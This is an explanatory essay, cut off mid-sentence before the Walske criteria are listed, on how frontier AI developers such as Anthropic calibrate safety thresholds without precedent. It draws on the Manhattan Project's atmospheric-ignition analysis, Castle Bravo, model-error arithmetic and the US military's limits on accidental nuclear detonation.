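# How a leading AI developer sets safety thresholds without a precedent

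## What a safety threshold is, and what the first developer to need one lacks

A safety threshold is a level, set in advance by an organisation, at which it must add protection or stop. Bridges have load limits and medicines have maximum doses. Companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems, began publishing their own thresholds in 2023. Most of these concern abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks on a large scale.

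An engineer who sets a load limit can consult a building code, read reports on bridges that collapsed and find out what other engineers do. A company whose new model is more capable than any before it has little of this guidance. There is no accident record for a kind of model that nobody has released, no regulator has named an acceptable level of risk, and no rival has yet faced the choice. The company must still decide whether the model is safe enough to sell, or even to use internally.

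Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, was in this position in the spring of 2026. It considered a new class of model, Mythos, so disruptive that no existing safeguards were adequate, and it gave access to only a handful of organisations. Less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it released a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards that keep everyday users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Both judgements may have been right, but Anthropic had no established standard for how good the safeguards had to be when it made them.

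*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, discusses why nobody can simply supply the missing figure. Unlike aviation regulators, who can work from empirical data and well-understood failures, AI developers have little history to draw on. Their systems may fail in ways that nobody has seen, and much of the harm depends on how people and institutions use the technology, which is hard to model. Written standards are of limited help. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most AI standards date from before general-purpose systems, and the technology changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form.

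An external reference is a standard, accident record or comparable practice from outside the organisation. A first mover is an organisation that faces a hazard before anyone else has set a standard for it. The role can pass from one company to another.

### Hazards, risks and limits

A hazard is anything that can cause harm. A model that can explain how to make a deadly virus is a hazard even if nobody ever asks it to. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, as in the definition Ziosi and colleagues take from international safety standards. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year that someone uses the model's explanation to kill 10,000 people is a risk of ten expected deaths a year.

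Risk tolerance is the level of risk that an organisation or a society agrees not to exceed. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 10% limit on the chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The figure only illustrates the form a limit could take, and 10% would be permissive. They would prefer to state severity in numbers too, as deaths or dollars per year, but accept a description of a scenario when nobody can credibly quantify the damage.

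A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of the ability to provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A safety margin is the distance an organisation deliberately keeps between what it does and the level at which it expects harm. For example, if a developer expects real danger once a model can guide a novice through nine of the ten steps of a dangerous procedure, and adds safeguards at six, its margin is three steps.

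Absolute risk is the total risk that a system creates, regardless of what other developers do. If a model gives terrorists a 2% chance per year of carrying out a major attack, its absolute risk is 2% per year. Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to what already exists, so if a rival already sells a model that gives the same terrorists the same help, the new model's marginal risk is close to zero.

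For a first mover, absolute and marginal risk are nearly the same, because marginal risk excludes only what search engines, textbooks and weaker models already provide. The two measures diverge for later developers. Once the first model is on sale, it counts as already available, so a company that releases an equally dangerous model a month later can truthfully say that it has added little risk. If the first mover misjudges its model's absolute risk and releases it, that model can therefore become the baseline other companies use to measure marginal risk.

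### Three decisions inside one threshold

A published threshold rests on three decisions, though it usually reads as a single rule. Campos and colleagues, most of whom are at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, separate these decisions more clearly than most developers do.

One decision is how much harm is acceptable. This is a value judgement, and in other dangerous industries companies do not make it themselves. In the United States, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Another decision is what to measure in place of the harm, since nobody can directly observe the probability of a future attack. A developer might use the model's score on a set of laboratory or hacking tasks. To choose the score that matters, the developer needs a theory of how the harm would come about. Campos and colleagues suggest,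 for instance, asking experts which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal gang's chance of planting malware in a large company by ten percentage points. The remaining decision is what to do when the model reaches that score. In their scheme, the developer must then have a safeguard of a stated, measurable strength.

The three are tied together, so that any two of them fix the third. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that a company will tolerate a 1% chance per year of a certain catastrophe, and that a model with a given test score would create a 5% chance if it had no safeguards. The safeguards must then stop at least four attempts in five:

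required share stopped = 1 − (tolerated risk ÷ unprotected risk) = 1 − (1% ÷ 5%) = 80%

If the best safeguards available stop only 60%, the company can stay within its tolerance only by limiting the model's capability to a level where the risk without safeguards is 2.5%. Campos and colleagues think this is usually the case for the gravest AI risks, because developers have few safeguards to choose from and can vary only the capability.

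The same calculation can show how much risk a company has accepted, given the model and safeguards it chose. A company that releases the 5% model with the 60% safeguards has accepted a 2% risk per year, even if it never wrote down or knew that number. In early 2025 Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that explicitly set a risk tolerance of the kind they describe. Developers set it implicitly through their choice of safeguards, and most outsiders could not tell what it was. A rule such as "once the model can help a novice make a weapon, we will add stronger safeguards" contains a measurement and a response. It does not state how much risk the company accepts, though it is easily mistaken for such a statement.

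A first mover can get each decision wrong. It may tolerate more harm than the people exposed to it would. It may pick a measurement that becomes a worse guide to the harm over time, as has happened with training compute. Compute was a fair guide to a model's abilities for some years, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that better algorithms may make it possible to build high-risk systems with less of it. The safeguard may also be weaker than its tests suggested. Errors in the underlying risk estimate are harder to notice than any of these, because every test result still looks right. If the unprotected risk in the example is really 10%, safeguards that stop exactly the required 80% leave a risk of 2%, twice the tolerance.

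Followers can copy the tolerance, the measurement or the response without the other two, and even a sound decision may not work for another company. A company that adopts the 80% safeguard for a more dangerous model, one with an unprotected risk of 10%, is left with a risk of 2%. A company that copies the test but has safeguards that stop only half of attempts is left with a risk of 2.5%, even with the original model. If ten companies copy the tolerance and each has an independent 1% chance per year of causing the catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them causes it in a given year is about 9.6%. In AI, an inherited error is a mistake in a first mover's standard that persists because later actors adopt the standard without working it out for themselves.

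### Frontier safety frameworks

An AI developer records these decisions in its frontier safety framework, a published policy that links the capabilities of its models to safeguards. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a framework too. Many other developers have since promised or published their own. A framework typically names the dangerous abilities the company will test for, the level that triggers action, and the protection that must then be in place. The Frontier Model Forum describes several kinds of trigger. Limits on computation are easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Limits on estimated risk most directly address what society cares about, but they need estimates that nobody can yet make reliably. Most developers have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise, and some start from an outcome they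 want to prevent and ask whether the model would uniquely enable it. Campos and colleagues argue that without a stated risk tolerance, risk can keep rising as models improve and safeguards fall behind, because the policy doesn't define how much risk is too much.

### Who leads in late 2026

A leading AI developer is one whose best models are among the most capable in the field, so it is the most likely to meet a new hazard first. In late 2026, the two companies with a serious claim to the title are Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and which of them is ahead depends on the test.

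Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on the composite index of the testing company Artificial Analysis (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), published nine days later, ranks Astra first and Fable second on a test of 206 very hard tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology and law. Astra scored 19.3%, Fable 16.4%, and the best model from any other company, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 10.9%. Astra and Fable also top the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

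This disagreement has come up before. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) placed Astra five points behind Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compared the same two models on Epoch's index and placed Astra ahead, 166 to 164. Astra led clearly in mathematics but trailed by three points in software engineering.

The lead also changes hands quickly. In June 2026, Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch's index by 161 to 160, putting Anthropic in first place for the first time since 2024, ProPakistani reported. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead, and Google was closer to the front than at any time since February, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. On the index of Artificial Analysis (2026), Google's best model scored 50 in late October, eight points behind the leader;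 three weeks later, a newer Google model scored 60, above Opus 5.5. Differences of a point or two deserve little weight. Epoch AI warns that its scores shift as new results come in, that developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks, and that a highly specialised model may score low overall while being very capable in its own field.

The warning about specialised models matters for safety thresholds because a company meets hazards one field at a time. General rankings are a poor guide to who will first build a model that can help with a weapon, and public comparisons are worst in the dangerous fields. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 76.3% on a cybersecurity test for Mythos 5.2, which vetted security teams can apply to use, and 61% for an OpenAI model, but each company's score rests on a different set of tasks. The table gives no competitor's score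 for protein design. Safeguards also distort the comparisons. Fable 5.2 passes many biology and cybersecurity questions to less capable models, and Kan and colleagues found that such safety filters lower the scores of both Fable and Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Neon did best on their biology tasks, largely, they say, because its rivals refused more often. So a company that acts on its own thresholds can look less capable than it is in its strongest field.

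These tests all cover models that outsiders can use. *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (Gizchina, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an internal model better than Mythos 5, its strongest public model at the time. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic public assessment of the catastrophic risks of its models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a news report, draws on more than two dozen sources to describe employees' fears that their companies' unreleased models are too unsafe to release. These fears are evidence that the gap between internal and public models worries the people closest to it, but they do not show which company's hidden model is stronger.

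A mandatory waiting period would narrow the gap. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a law requiring developers to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the model to be in public use for at least 90 days first. Until such a rule exists, the public evidence supports only the conclusion that the first developer to need a threshold for the next serious hazard will probably be Anthropic or OpenAI, with Google not far behind, and that outsiders may not learn which until well after the company has had to choose its threshold.

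That leaves open how a first mover can calibrate a threshold (choose a level that matches the risk it means to accept) without an external reference, and whether the organisations that come after it inherit its errors. Frontier AI has too short a record to settle either question on its own. The people who built the first nuclear weapons, flew the first crewed spacecraft and gave new medicines to the first patients had to choose numbers and procedures in much the same position, and enough time has passed to compare their choices with what happened.

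## The Manhattan Project's check on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had no accident record because nobody had set off a nuclear explosion before. In 1942, three years before the first test, one of its physicists asked whether such an explosion might set fire to the air.

The planned bomb would release energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Light nuclei also release energy when they fuse, or join together, but because they repel each other electrically, they fuse readily only at very high temperatures. Edward Teller already hoped to use the heat of a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. At Berkeley in the summer of 1942, he asked what the same heat would do to the nitrogen in the air. If two nitrogen nuclei fused and heated their neighbours enough to fuse as well,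 the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

J. Robert Oppenheimer convened the July meeting, and *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists eight other physicists there, including Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski. Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to discuss the problem with his superior, Arthur Compton, at Compton's holiday home on a lake in Michigan. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Compton later recalled that they decided experiments were needed to confirm that no runaway reaction would happen.

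Meanwhile, Bethe did the calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he told Horgan in a 1991 interview (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). He remembered Teller and Oppenheimer quickly accepting this result. Teller later gave the problem to Konopinski at Los Alamos, and Bethe thought Konopinski's much fuller calculations settled the question.

Some of the experiments that Compton remembered asking for had not been done when the project tested its first bomb, in the Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945. Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. There was better evidence on the other half of the problem, how fast a fireball loses energy. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, describes secret wartime accelerator experiments at the University of Notre Dame that supported Compton's estimates of the loss.

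Bethe told Horgan that on the day of the Trinity test he was completely certain the atmosphere would not ignite, and worried only that the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design, would fail. Enrico Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, to relieve the tension. Teller's own view is less clear. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. But he was arguing for the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to make its risk look small by comparison.

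### Energy gained and energy lost

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote the fullest surviving version of the argument in a classified Los Alamos report, LA-602, in August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but it is unpublished, so outsiders can't check how closely the 1946 argument follows the one the project relied on for the test.

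The report rests on one comparison. For burning to spread, each newly heated region of air must gain energy from fusion faster than it loses energy by radiation. The three physicists therefore calculated a ratio:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

Above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out. Below 1, it could spread.

They first estimated how much energy fusion would produce. They focused on nitrogen because oxygen and the rarer gases in air have more stable nuclei and would yield little energy. The rate of fusion depends on how densely the nitrogen nuclei are packed, how fast they move, and their cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. Nobody knew the cross section, so the physicists used the full geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), in effect assuming that every sufficiently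 energetic collision ends in fusion. They also assumed that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy released when two nitrogen nuclei turn into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). The other likely reactions would release less. Two nuclei merging and giving off a gamma ray would release more, but the physicists excluded this reaction because it is rare and the gamma ray's energy would not help the burning to spread. At first, they also assumed that all the energy stayed where the reaction produced it. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a forum essay that works through the report, quotes their policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable".

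The energy loss comes from electrons. Fast alpha particles share their energy with other nuclei and, more slowly, with the electrons around them. When an electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off X-rays called bremsstrahlung, or "braking radiation". Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. The electrons therefore stay cooler than the nuclei and settle at the temperature where they radiate energy as fast as they receive it. The physicists calculated that temperature to find the rate of loss.

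At the lower end of the temperature range studied, air loses energy thousands of times faster than it gains it. The ratio of loss to gain shrinks as the air gets hotter, which the report calls a "disquieting feature", and falls to about 1.6 just beyond a temperature of 10 MeV.

A factor of 1.6 would be a thin margin if a bomb could reach 10 MeV, but that corresponds to more than 100 billion degrees. Bethe (1946), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the air around an atomic bomb at about one million degrees. The bomb would also have to heat a ball of air at least 57 metres in radius, because alpha particles travel about that far before giving up their energy. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* puts the Trinity bomb about eight orders of magnitude short of doing so. In a ball that large, X-rays would also collide with hot electrons on the way out and carry off more energy.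 On the essay's reading of the report, this effect could increase the margin by up to 340%.

The physicists concluded in their summary that no self-propagating reaction was "likely" to start, but they did not claim to have proved it impossible. They left open a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in a more complicated way than they had modelled, and warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. They called for more work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

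The experimental data came in the 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion of nitrogen, oxygen and similar nuclei. The laboratory did not directly tell its young experimenters why anyone wanted the data. Wiescher and Langanke report that the measured probability of fusion was lower than the geometric value in the 1946 report. This confirmed that the assumption was pessimistic, but the project had relied on it for years before anyone could know that.

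### The three-in-a-million limit

According to a well-known story, the decision to test the bomb depended on a numerical threshold. The novelist Pearl Buck told the story in a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, based on a conversation with Compton. By her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the earth had been above about three in a million, but the figure was slightly lower and the project went on. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage.

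If this is true, it is a very early example of a risk tolerance for a global catastrophe. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would mean about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later.

There are good reasons to doubt the figure. It appeared fourteen years after the test, in Buck's paraphrase, and Horgan's retelling changes it to one in three million, which is nine times lower. Most importantly, nobody has produced a calculation it could have come from. LA-602 compares two rates of energy flow, and a ratio of 1.6 or 1,000 cannot be turned into a probability without assumptions that are not in the report. According to Bethe, Compton had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's.

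Bethe publicly rejected the figure in 1976, after the radiation physicist Horace Dudley had revived it in the *Bulletin*. Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" because it was simply impossible. The government asked the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory to reassess the danger, and the director also concluded that igniting the air or the sea was impossible.

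Bethe was surely right that nobody had derived a probability of three in a million. But when he called ignition "impossible" in 1976, he made a stronger claim than any in the 1946 report, and he had the Oak Ridge measurements and three decades of nuclear tests to draw on. Compton may also have had a personal limit in mind, since he told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. There is no good evidence, though, that the project based its decision on a number. It appears to have used a less formal rule, going ahead because the physicists who understood the problem best had convinced one another that ignition could not happen. Whether that rule was adequate depends on how often such experts are wrong.

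### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), but the actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours. According to *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation, and the task force had to evacuate three atolls. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

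The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. Lithium-6 readily absorbs a neutron and produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers supposedly treated lithium-7 as nearly inert, but a fast neutron can break it apart and release tritium too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) give this explanation in *Probing the Improbable* and say that lithium-7 contributed most of the explosion's energy.

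This explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, ran the problem through modern Los Alamos weapons codes and found that lithium-7 added little to Bravo's yield. At their request, colleagues at Livermore checked this independently with Livermore's codes and got similar results.

The lithium story was plausible because the reaction was poorly understood. One of the first published estimates, which covered only part of the reaction, appeared on the day of the test and gave a cross section of 50 thousandths of a barn. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate of 325 thousandths, close to the modern value of 302. Because this large correction came so soon after the test, poor knowledge of the reaction seemed to explain the surprising result, and the account spread to internal Los Alamos documents and popular histories. Bates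 and Chadwick suspect some other fault in the calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, but they think the real reason may never be known.

Either way, skilled physicists with a great deal at stake got the yield wrong by a factor of about two. The newer account is, if anything, more worrying, because a laboratory can add an omitted reaction to a checklist but can't easily guard against a mistake that nobody can identify. In this case, the laboratory believed for decades that it had identified the mistake.

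Bravo is weaker evidence about atmospheric ignition than it may seem. Its designers were trying to predict a yield, so being off by a factor of two was a failure, whereas the ignition calculation only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains. Doubling the gains would reduce a safety factor of 1,000 to 500, and losses would still far exceed gains. It would reduce a safety factor of 1.6 to 0.8, so gains would exceed losses, but only at a temperature that no bomb could produce.

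### Adding the chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues use Bravo to illustrate a general problem with very small risk estimates. A calculation gives the probability of harm on the condition that the calculation is sound. To get the actual probability, one must also allow for model error, the chance that the reasoning behind the estimate is itself wrong:

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

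The vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, a catastrophe probably won't follow, so the reader puts that at one in a thousand as well. Then:

P(harm) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

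The answer is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of the risk comes from the second term, so making the original calculation more precise would barely help. With larger calculated risks, the same two assumptions hardly matter:

| Risk according to the calculation | Risk after allowing for a flaw | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 |
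| 1 in a million | about 2 in a million | 2.0 |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million | 1,001 |
| zero | 1 in a million | – |

The last row applies to Bethe's claim that igniting the atmosphere was "impossible". Even when an argument gives a risk of zero, that figure leaves out the risk that remains if the argument is wrong.

One in a thousand is not too high an estimate of how often such arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, which put the risk of destroying the earth below two in a billion per year, needed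 around 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the analysis would be about 0.3%. Outsiders did find a flaw in it, after the collider had been running for five years. The corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so the flaw made the original figure unreliable without showing that the danger was real.

Extra uncertainty can lower a middling risk estimate as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. A serious difficulty with the formula is that nobody knows how likely harm is if the argument fails. The one-in-a-thousand figure in the example is a guess, and the final estimate changes in proportion to it. The formula is therefore better for showing that a claimed risk is too low to believe than for finding the right one.

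Suppose the argument against ignition had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the risk was zero if the argument was sound. To keep the total risk below a limit like Compton's, three in a million, the chance of ignition given a flaw would have to be below 0.3%. If the chance of a flaw were one in a hundred, that figure would have to be below 0.03%. No calculation of nitrogen fusion could establish that by itself, however carefully Konopinski did it.

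### Why physicists could bound this hazard

A second argument can help if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the same guess of a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster when both are flawed, the total risk falls from one in a million to one in a billion.

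In his 1946 article, Bethe's main argument was that ignition involved only familiar physics. Particles in air heated by a bomb have less energy than those physicists normally used in the laboratory, so he was extrapolating downwards from experiments, where the theory had always been reliable. The main danger was an undiscovered resonance, a particular energy at which a reaction becomes much more likely. Even with the strongest possible resonance, his result was many powers of ten short of a chain reaction. At 20 million degrees, far hotter than the air around a bomb, the most likely reactions he considered produced too little energy by a factor of at least 10²⁶.

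Bethe's other argument was based on the stars, which contain all the elements that are abundant in air and water, at temperatures up to about 20 million degrees. If those elements reacted readily, the stars would already have used them up or would be producing much more energy. This gave the Manhattan Project an external reference for a hazard that nobody on earth had faced before. Bethe called the argument supplementary because astronomers inferred the temperatures inside stars from theory, so his two arguments were not fully independent.

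It also mattered that nobody was trying to defeat the calculation. Nitrogen nuclei fuse at the same rate whoever sets off the bomb and whatever that person intends, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could cover every case at once by giving each unknown its worst physically plausible value. Another country's laboratory could rely on their result just as safely, provided that its bombs stayed within the range they had considered. By contrast, someone who wants a dangerous answer from an AI model can try one approach after another until a safeguard fails.

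That proviso was the weak point, because bombs quickly became more powerful. Bethe thought any conceivable improvement would probably still be safe, but he called a detailed new study "absolutely essential" before each test of an improved design. By 1961 the Soviet Union had exploded a 50-megaton bomb, some 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity, without igniting the air. Bethe's margins were many times larger than an error like Bravo's. The US military had no such bound from physics when it decided how small a chance of accidental detonation to accept.

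## How the US military chose an acceptable chance of accidental nuclear detonation

Until the mid-1950s, American crews prevented accidental nuclear explosions by keeping the nuclear material out of a bomb until shortly before they meant to use it. According to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, five accidents involved American nuclear weapons in 1950 alone, but none could have caused a nuclear explosion. Stevens, who spent three decades at Sandia, the laboratory that designs much of the safety equipment in American nuclear weapons, called this protection "absolute, not probabilistic" in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001). Newer weapons left the factory with the nuclear material sealed inside, which made them quicker to use. Their safety depended on switches and other parts that could fail, so the military had to choose an acceptable probability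 of accidental detonation.

The US military at first set several different limits on the chance of accidental nuclear detonation. In 1957 analysts at the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, a military nuclear weapons agency, compared the requirements for weapons then planned or approved. For a weapon in storage, the permitted chance ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, and nobody had explained the differences. The agency's discussion paper *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957) was an attempt to derive the limits properly. According to a note at the front, the commander had not approved its conclusions.

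### Natural disasters as an external reference

The analysts found only one earlier study that might provide a logical basis for a limit, a 1955 study by the Army's Office of Special Weapons Development. The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, could not find an available copy, so this section relies on the 1957 description of it.

The Army listed the major American catastrophes of the previous 50 years. It used the deaths and property damage in each to work out what size of nuclear explosion would have been equally destructive, then plotted how often disasters of each size had happened. The Army reasoned that because the nation had survived these disasters, it could survive accidental nuclear explosions at a similar rate. It proposed accepting accidental explosions at the full disaster rate in wartime and at about a tenth of that rate in peacetime.

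| Size of explosion | Permitted accidents per year in peacetime | Deaths per accident that this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 1 in 100,000 | 5,000,000 |
| 1–10 megatons | 1 in 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 kilotons–1 megaton | 1 in 3,300 | 170,000 |
| 10–100 kilotons | 1 in 500 | 25,000 |
| 1–10 kilotons | 1 in 125 | 6,300 |
| 0.1–1 kiloton | 1 in 20 | 1,000 |

A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The last column is a reconstruction, explained below. Together, the peacetime rates allow about one accidental nuclear explosion every 17 years, nearly always of a small weapon.

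The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the 1957 report through a freedom of information request and described the Army's rule in the book *Command and Control* (2013). By Schlosser's account, the Army counted the lives and property lost to natural disasters, and argued for permitting accidental nuclear explosions on American soil as often as similarly devastating earthquakes, floods and tornadoes. Hellman, in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, took the rule to be about deaths: accidental explosions should kill no more Americans in an average year than natural disasters do. But Hellman also pointed out that the 1957 text never says this outright. As a formula, the rule would be:

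acceptable annual probability = tolerated annual deaths ÷ deaths per detonation

Hellman put the number of tolerated deaths at about 500 a year. Weather had killed an average of 527 Americans a year in recent decades, and earthquakes killed fewer than seven a year between 1907 and 1957. If 500 deaths are tolerated, a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the largest weapons implies that one accident would kill 50 million people, about a third of the US population at the time. Hellman found this ridiculous and suspected sloppy work.

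Hellman seems to have overlooked the peacetime reduction, which makes the result much more plausible. Reducing 500 deaths a year to a tenth gives 50, which lowers the implied toll for the largest weapons to 5 million. The other tolls in the table, calculated the same way, are believable averages for accidents that might happen near a city or at a remote base. So the 1957 figures fit a rule about deaths better than Hellman thought, although this doesn't prove that the Army used one.

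Hellman also checked how the limits change with yield, the energy of the explosion. The area an explosion devastates grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its yield. A weapon with ten times the yield should therefore kill about 4.6 times as many people, and its acceptable probability of accidental detonation should be 4.6 times lower. The Army's rates follow this pattern to within a factor of about two.

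Basing the limit on natural disasters had advantages. There were 50 years of data on floods and hurricanes but no record of accidental nuclear explosions, and the method set stricter limits for more destructive weapons. Its weakness was that it treated disasters Americans had survived as risks they had accepted, though they had never agreed to them. Analysts at the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project saw part of this problem. They wrote that people treat acts of nature as "tragic but unavoidable" but would probably blame an accidental explosion on the "irresponsible" military and scientists. They also noted that an accidental explosion, unlike a hurricane, might start a war: an enemy might attack because the accident had destroyed American weapons, or the United States might mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate. A limit based on deaths from one explosion leaves out deaths from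 such a war. Stevens rejected the whole approach, calling attempts to compare nuclear weapons with other risks "at best counterproductive".

### From a national rate to a limit for each weapon

A designer needs a limit for one weapon, so the 1957 analysts converted the national rates:

acceptable probability per weapon = acceptable accidents per year × years in stockpile ÷ number of weapons

Suppose that an accident with a certain weapon would kill 100,000 people and that the country tolerates 50 such deaths a year. The acceptable rate is 50 ÷ 100,000, or 1 in 2,000 per year. If there are 10,000 of these weapons and each stays in the stockpile for ten years, the limit for each is 0.0005 × 10 ÷ 10,000, or 1 in 2 million over its life. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

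| Assumption changed | Limit per weapon over its life |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2 million |
| Ten times the yield | 1 in 9.3 million |
| 30,000 weapons instead of 10,000 | 1 in 6 million |
| 30 years in the stockpile instead of 10 | 1 in 670,000 |

The limit in the last row allows the same risk per year as the original, although its stated probability is three times as high. A probability limit means little without the time period and number of weapons it covers.

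The analysts then calculated the chance that the country would get through a period with no accident. Hellman and a colleague, Richard Duda, worked out that the unstated period must have been ten years, and thought that far too short. For the smallest weapons the chance was only 60%, which the analysts considered too low, so they tightened the limit they had first based on the disaster record. They finally recommended one design goal for all weapons, a chance of accidental detonation from all causes of less than 1 in 10 million over a weapon's life.

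They also allowed looser limits if the goal made a weapon "militarily unusable". For a weapon loaded on an aircraft or missile, the maximum was 1 in 50,000 above 10 kilotons and 1 in 10,000 below. With 10,000 weapons in that condition, a limit of 1 in 50,000 permits an average of 0.2 accidents over the weapons' lives, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 permits one. Weaver, following Schlosser, reports these as chances per decade of one in five for hydrogen bombs and 100% for atomic bombs, although an average of one accident means about a 63% chance of at least one. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project assumed that only a tenth of the stockpile would be ready for use at any time. Even so, its analysts were prepared to accept a 22% chance of an accident over ten years with ready weapons of 1 to 10 kilotons.

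Human error was the other large uncertainty. The requirements of the time covered only random component failures, and the analysts thought this gave an unrealistic picture of safety. They assumed, from limited knowledge and what they called "educated guesses", that component failures would cause about a tenth as many accidents as human error. They therefore gave designers a limit ten times stricter than the overall one, 1 in 100 million for most stored weapons. They left the rest of the allowance for human error, though they had no way to check whether people would stay within it.

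### The Walske criteria

Ten years later, a typical requirement still limited the chance of accidental detonation to one in a million without saying whether this meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. Carl Walske, a Defense Department official, chaired the committee that dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of building the weapons. According to Stevens, Walske worried about how the requirement would look to politicians. If it applied to each weapon, 10,000 weapons would together create a 1 in 100 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion, which nobody in authority could accept. Sandia's designers said they had meant a one in a million chance of detonation in each accident.

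Walske suggested separate limits for accidents and everyday conditions, and issued them in a letter on 14 March 1968. They are known as the Walske criteria:

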